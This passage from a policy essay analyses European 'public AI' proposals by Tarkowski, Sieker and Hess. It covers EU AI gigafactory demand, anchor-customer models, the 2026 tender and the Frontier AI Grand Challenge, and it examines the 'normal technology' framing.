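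The white paper drew interest in Brussels. In January 2026, two members of the European Parliament co-hosted an event at which Tarkowski and Sieker launched a follow-up policy brief, according to Open Future's *Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026).

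## Applying public AI to European policy

After the white paper, Sieker turned to the EU's existing spending plans. He wrote one paper with Julia Christina Hess about the EU's AI gigafactories and another with Tarkowski about its overall AI strategy.

### The gigafactory plan

The European Commission set out the gigafactories in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025. It was already adding AI chips to public supercomputers, which it calls AI factories, for researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. By late 2025 there were 19 AI factories, the largest with up to 25,000 processors. The EU also wanted up to five gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 processors comparable to Nvidia's H100, according to Tarkowski and Sieker's *European Public AI* (2026). A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital costs.

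The Commission's documents give different purposes for the sites. The Action Plan mentions models "with hundreds of trillions of parameters", which only a leading AI lab would train. The Apply AI strategy of October 2025 adds defence, space and self-driving cars, which suggests many kinds of users. In slides for an event of Vienna's Chamber of Labour in March 2026, Hess (2026) wrote that there was "no agreement on the purpose!"

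### Who would use the machines

In October 2025, Sieker published *Built for Purpose?* (Hess and Sieker, 2025) with Hess, who studies the chip industry at interface, a Berlin think tank. The paper argues that the Commission treats a shortage of compute as Europe's main problem and neglects demand, even though a data centre worth billions is a good investment only if people use it.

They first counted the models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, taking 33 from Epoch AI's list and adding three themselves. American labs had made 28 of the 36, and five labs accounted for 25. Europe had two, both from the French company Mistral. The threshold is the scale of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so the count includes models that others had long since overtaken and doesn't show exactly who was at the frontier in late 2025.

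Hess and Sieker then mapped clusters of more than 30,000 chips in the United States and Europe, both running and announced, and sorted them by who uses them.

| How users get compute | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Labs build their own clusters | Google, Meta, xAI | None at this scale |
| A lab is the anchor customer and takes most or all of a site | OpenAI with Microsoft and Oracle, Anthropic with Amazon | Mistral with Fluidstack in France, OpenAI with Nscale in Norway |
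| Many clients rent capacity | CoreWeave, Oracle | Nebius in Finland, Sesterce in France |

Many sizes are missing from the map, and it has some errors. For example, the third phase of xAI's Colossus cluster starts in 2029 in one table and in 2026 in another. These problems don't affect the basic pattern, which is that builders of very large clusters are AI labs, have a lab as their main customer, or are counting on renting to many clients.

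Hess and Sieker think the last of these suits Europe best. Mistral is the only European lab that could fill a gigafactory, and it already had a partner for a huge campus near Paris. But companies, start-ups and universities need more commercial computing than the AI factories can offer. Another policy brief from interface found that research institutions dominate the groups behind the factories, and that only two of the 13 it examined had no academic partner.

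A gigafactory with many clients would have to compete with "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips and often began as cryptocurrency miners. Neoclouds tend to be cheap, and some of the leading ones, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so customers can already find a European supplier. Hess and Sieker therefore want gigafactories to compete on service by offering help for beginners, ready-made software and continuing support. A site could also reserve compute for public AI models or pool the demand of one industry, such as carmaking in Germany. Hess and Sieker recommend that bidders submit demand estimates backed by letters of intent.

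They offer no estimate of their own and admit that demand from smaller users is difficult to assess. They define a low-to-moderate workload as one that runs on a few chips, or a few dozen at most, for hours to a few days. By a rough calculation, if a typical job took 20 chips for two days, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need 5,000 jobs running at once, and 2,500 new ones every day, to stay full. Services that run around the clock, such as a chatbot for a national tax office, would help to fill it, but it would still need to find many customers.

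### The case for an anchor customer

A single contract with an anchor customer keeps the site busy from the first day, and lenders know who will pay them back. Early use matters because the chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them.

Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a large model, usually needs thousands of closely connected chips in one place. Hess and Sieker cite one estimate that 100,000 H100s could repeat the training of GPT-4 in four days, compared with about three months on 20,000 to 24,000 older chips for the original. Thousands of small, unrelated jobs do not need such a network and could run in several smaller data centres. If Europe has only small jobs to run, there seems to be little reason to build gigafactories. Hess and Sieker say that only the anchor model would achieve the Commission's original aim of training frontier models.

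Finding customers for the EU's planned AI gigafactories is difficult. According to Techzine's *EU's €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*, Mistral has announced a 1.2 billion dollar data centre investment in Sweden and raised hundreds of millions of euros for a site near Paris. An American lab could use a gigafactory's full capacity, but European taxpayers would then help strengthen companies Europe wants to depend on less. Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask in the subtitle of *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories*, a study for the Brussels think tank CEPS, whether the sites will be "cathedrals in the desert".

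The best candidate for an anchor customer may be a public one. If Europe trained the near-frontier model that Sieker has called for since the white paper, the team training it would need a large block of compute for months, which would in effect make it an anchor customer. Hess and Sieker mention public AI models only as one possible use of reserved capacity, but together with the white paper their argument points to a mixed site that would mainly serve a public model and also take smaller clients.

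Tarkowski and Sieker would probably reply that a strong open model needs much less compute than a leading American one. They contrast such a model with GPT-5, which reportedly took about 100,000 chips across two training runs. Their claim may well be true of a strong model, but it is less certain for one meant to stay near the frontier.

### Sovereignty as resilience

In their January 2026 brief, Tarkowski and Sieker start from Europe's dependence on foreign technology. They cite an estimate that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on cloud and software services, 83 percent of which goes to American providers. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $19 billion in the EU.

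They use "sovereignty" to mean resilience, the "ability to sustain critical capabilities under stress", and do not conclude that Europe should make everything itself. For instance, compute for hospitals or defence could be located in the EU and belong to European operators, even if the parts came from elsewhere.

This is a sensible definition because, as Hess and Sieker also conclude, the supply chain for AI chips makes full independence unattainable. But resilience in this sense protects against some shocks much better than others. If an American cloud provider cut off a European hospital, a European data centre could keep the hospital's systems running. If the US government stopped exports of AI chips, the same data centre could keep using the chips it had but would slowly fall behind. Tarkowski and Sieker do not say which shocks Europe should prepare for or how long it should be able to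 withstand them, so a government could not easily tell whether it had become resilient enough.

### What the brief asks of the EU

Tarkowski and Sieker accept most of the EU's programmes but object to their lack of public purpose. In their view, the AI Continent Action Plan treats compute, data and models as separate technical tasks, and its most significant shortcoming is that it does not direct these investments towards public AI applications. They also say the plan fails to recognise the value of open-source AI, which is a little unfair, since they acknowledge elsewhere that it refers to open-source collaboration.

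They have a different concern about Apply AI, which covers 11 sectors and more than €1 billion of planned investment. It encourages organisations to consider AI first when they have a problem to solve. They think that without conditions on access and public control, the money will mostly subsidise private companies and spread proprietary tools. They add that Europe can't spend the same money on other things, and that sometimes the right decision is not to use AI.

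On compute, they repeat the case for many clients and ask the Commission to explicitly prioritise public AI. They want gigafactories to store open datasets and models permanently and to run public AI services as well as train models. Running services on public machines would fill a gap identified in the white paper.

On models, they focus on the Frontier AI Initiative, a part of Apply AI meant to speed up European work on the most capable systems. They want it to produce a family of permanently open, democratically governed models, and smaller ones for speech, translation and particular sciences. They also propose benchmarks that measure how well a model serves public goals. Their standard for openness is looser than the white paper's. They want training data to be open "wherever possible" and the rest to be fully documented. This eases the white paper's conflict between full openness and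 sensitive data, but makes the models somewhat harder to reproduce.

Tarkowski and Sieker ask the EU to confirm that its copyright exceptions for text and data mining cover training AI models on lawfully accessible material. They also want researchers to be allowed to share the datasets they prepare under these exceptions. The recommendation would give developers more certainty, but perhaps not much more data, because the general exception lets rights holders opt out and, as Tarkowski and Sieker observe, more and more of them are doing so. Many publishers would dislike the proposal, which is some evidence that the Bertelsmann company does not dictate the foundation's positions.

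For material that is missing or inaccessible, they suggest a European data commons run by the "data labs" that the EU is attaching to its AI factories. The labs would create datasets for specific public needs, with access rules that depend on how sensitive the data are.

### The launch in the European Parliament

Sieker presented the brief in the European Parliament on 13 January 2026, at a lunch event that MEPs Michał Kobosko and Sergey Lagodinsky hosted with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Mozilla, Open Future and the Democratic Tech Alliance. This account comes from Open Future, Tarkowski's organisation.

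Two officials from the Commission's digital department replied. Grażyna Piesiewicz, head of the high-performance computing unit, said that Europe was trying to move beyond the idea of an AI race and treated AI as essential infrastructure, with measures covering the full stack. She cited Destination Earth, a climate model that has cost more than €500 million, and described it as open and sovereign. Małgorzata Nikowska, head of the unit for AI innovation and policy coordination, defended the EU's plan as an original approach that builds on Europe's start-ups, engineers and research.

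The replies were friendly but committed the Commission to very little. Piesiewicz used almost the same language as the brief, but according to Open Future, neither official promised to reserve compute for public models or make open source a condition of funding. Lagodinsky went further, proposing to set aside part of the EU budget for public AI.

Another speaker, Sebastiano Toffaletti of the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, advised such firms to run open-source models on their own servers. He unintentionally raised a problem for the gigafactories, because Hess and Sieker hope these firms will be among their clients. The advice becomes more attractive as open models improve.

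### What the EU has decided since

The EU has kept its plan for AI gigafactories but changed their number, size and funding. It adopted the legal framework at the start of 2026, and on 30 July its supercomputing body, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, opened the tender. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the new plan as up to seven sites, four with at least 75,000 AI chips and three with at least 100,000.

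*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the total at about €30 billion, of which €10 billion should come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. In both of Sieker's papers, a €20 billion fund would pay for a third of the cost of the sites, which implied a total of €60 billion. The public share is still a third, but of a much smaller sum, and most of it is uncertain. The EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which member states must at least match, and another €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget.

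Zuzanna Warso explains in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that governments promise in advance to buy computing time from the gigafactories instead of paying for their construction. The tender calls this role "strategic anchor customer". The EU may buy time worth up to 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match this. The operator has to find customers for the remaining computing time.

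The tender thus combines the two models that Hess and Sieker contrasted. Bidders must also prove demand with letters of intent or contracts, as Hess and Sieker had recommended, though there is no evidence that the Commission got the idea from them. However, the letters can come from anywhere. The large American cloud companies may be anchor customers, and the services they run on a site may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions.

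Those conditions otherwise come close to sovereignty as resilience. The coordinator must be under European control, the infrastructure must be in the EU, and a European software stack must be working by the fourth year. Most of the hardware will still be foreign. CDE Almería, a Spanish documentation centre on the EU, reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies.

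The first deadline for bids was 12 November 2026, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that the Commission had received none and had moved the date to 3 December. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gave bidders for one of the two lots until 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported a further extension to 30 December, presumably for the other lot. According to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), sites are expected to start work within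 18 months of selection, which would now mean the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

The EU has moved faster on models. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition under Apply AI to train one European model with at least 400 billion parameters. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge* (2026) describes the aim as models that can "outperform current global state-of-the-art systems". A group led by the Italian company Domyn won in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The group will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages.

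This meets the brief's demand for openness, but Tarkowski and Sieker also wanted a family of models under democratic control, and a company leads this project. The resources look small for building a frontier model. The AI Track's *EU Selects EUROPA Consortium to Build Open Frontier AI Model* reports that the award is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year. Meeting the minimum model size would not show that the model is at the frontier either, since DeepSeek's R1 was already well above that size in January 2025.

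### AI as a "normal technology"

Both the white paper and the brief treat AI as a "normal technology". The phrase comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. Tarkowski and Sieker use it to distance themselves from both "uncritical techno-optimism" and warnings about existential risk. Some developers expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, within a decade. Tarkowski and Sieker think such predictions distract from the dependence and other risks AI creates now.

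The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Public AI*, a web page about the brief, explains the term differently. It describes AI as normal because it is something that political and social decisions shape, "rather than an autonomous force beyond democratic control". That could be true even if AI changed the world very quickly, but the brief's strategy also depends on the change being gradual. The strategy relies on new institutions and on data centres that will open in 2028, so it assumes that the important decisions will not have been made by then.

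Rapid AI progress in 2026, above all in mathematics and programming, has made that assumption harder to defend. Its defenders can answer that adoption can lag behind ability, and that a model may solve research problems years before a tax office has reorganised its work around one. This is a good answer for public services, Sieker's main concern. It is weaker for computer security, because criminals can download an open-weight model without going through a procurement process, and for AI research, because the labs can use their own new models at once.

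The premise that most of the benefit comes from slow and careful adoption does not fit well with the call for a model near the frontier. If the premise is right, an open model that trails by a year would be good enough for nearly all public tasks, and the money might be better spent on training civil servants. Europe might still want its own model in case foreign developers stop releasing theirs, but that is a reason to want a reliable model more than a leading one.

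The brief seems to leave open how capable public AI models should be. It calls for flagship models that are "state of the art", then says that matching the strongest commercial models may be neither feasible nor desirable. In a December 2025 post for the OECD's AI policy site, Sieker, Tarkowski, Albert Cañigueral and Luca Cominassi wrote that public AI should not aim to compete with commercial systems, but that its models should still be "as close as possible to the frontier of capabilities".

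Tarkowski and Sieker hope that distillation will keep costs down, and cite DeepSeek and K2-Think as capable models that needed relatively few resources. But distillation requires a stronger teacher model. If a foreign company owns the teacher, the public model can keep up with the most advanced models cheaply only as long as that company allows it, which is the kind of dependence the brief is meant to reduce.

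If AI turns out not to be a normal technology with gradual effects, the case for a public frontier model becomes stronger, because private control would matter far more. But releasing such a model openly would also be more dangerous. Tarkowski and Sieker call open source a non-negotiable principle for the Frontier AI Initiative, which is much easier to defend if the gradual view is right.
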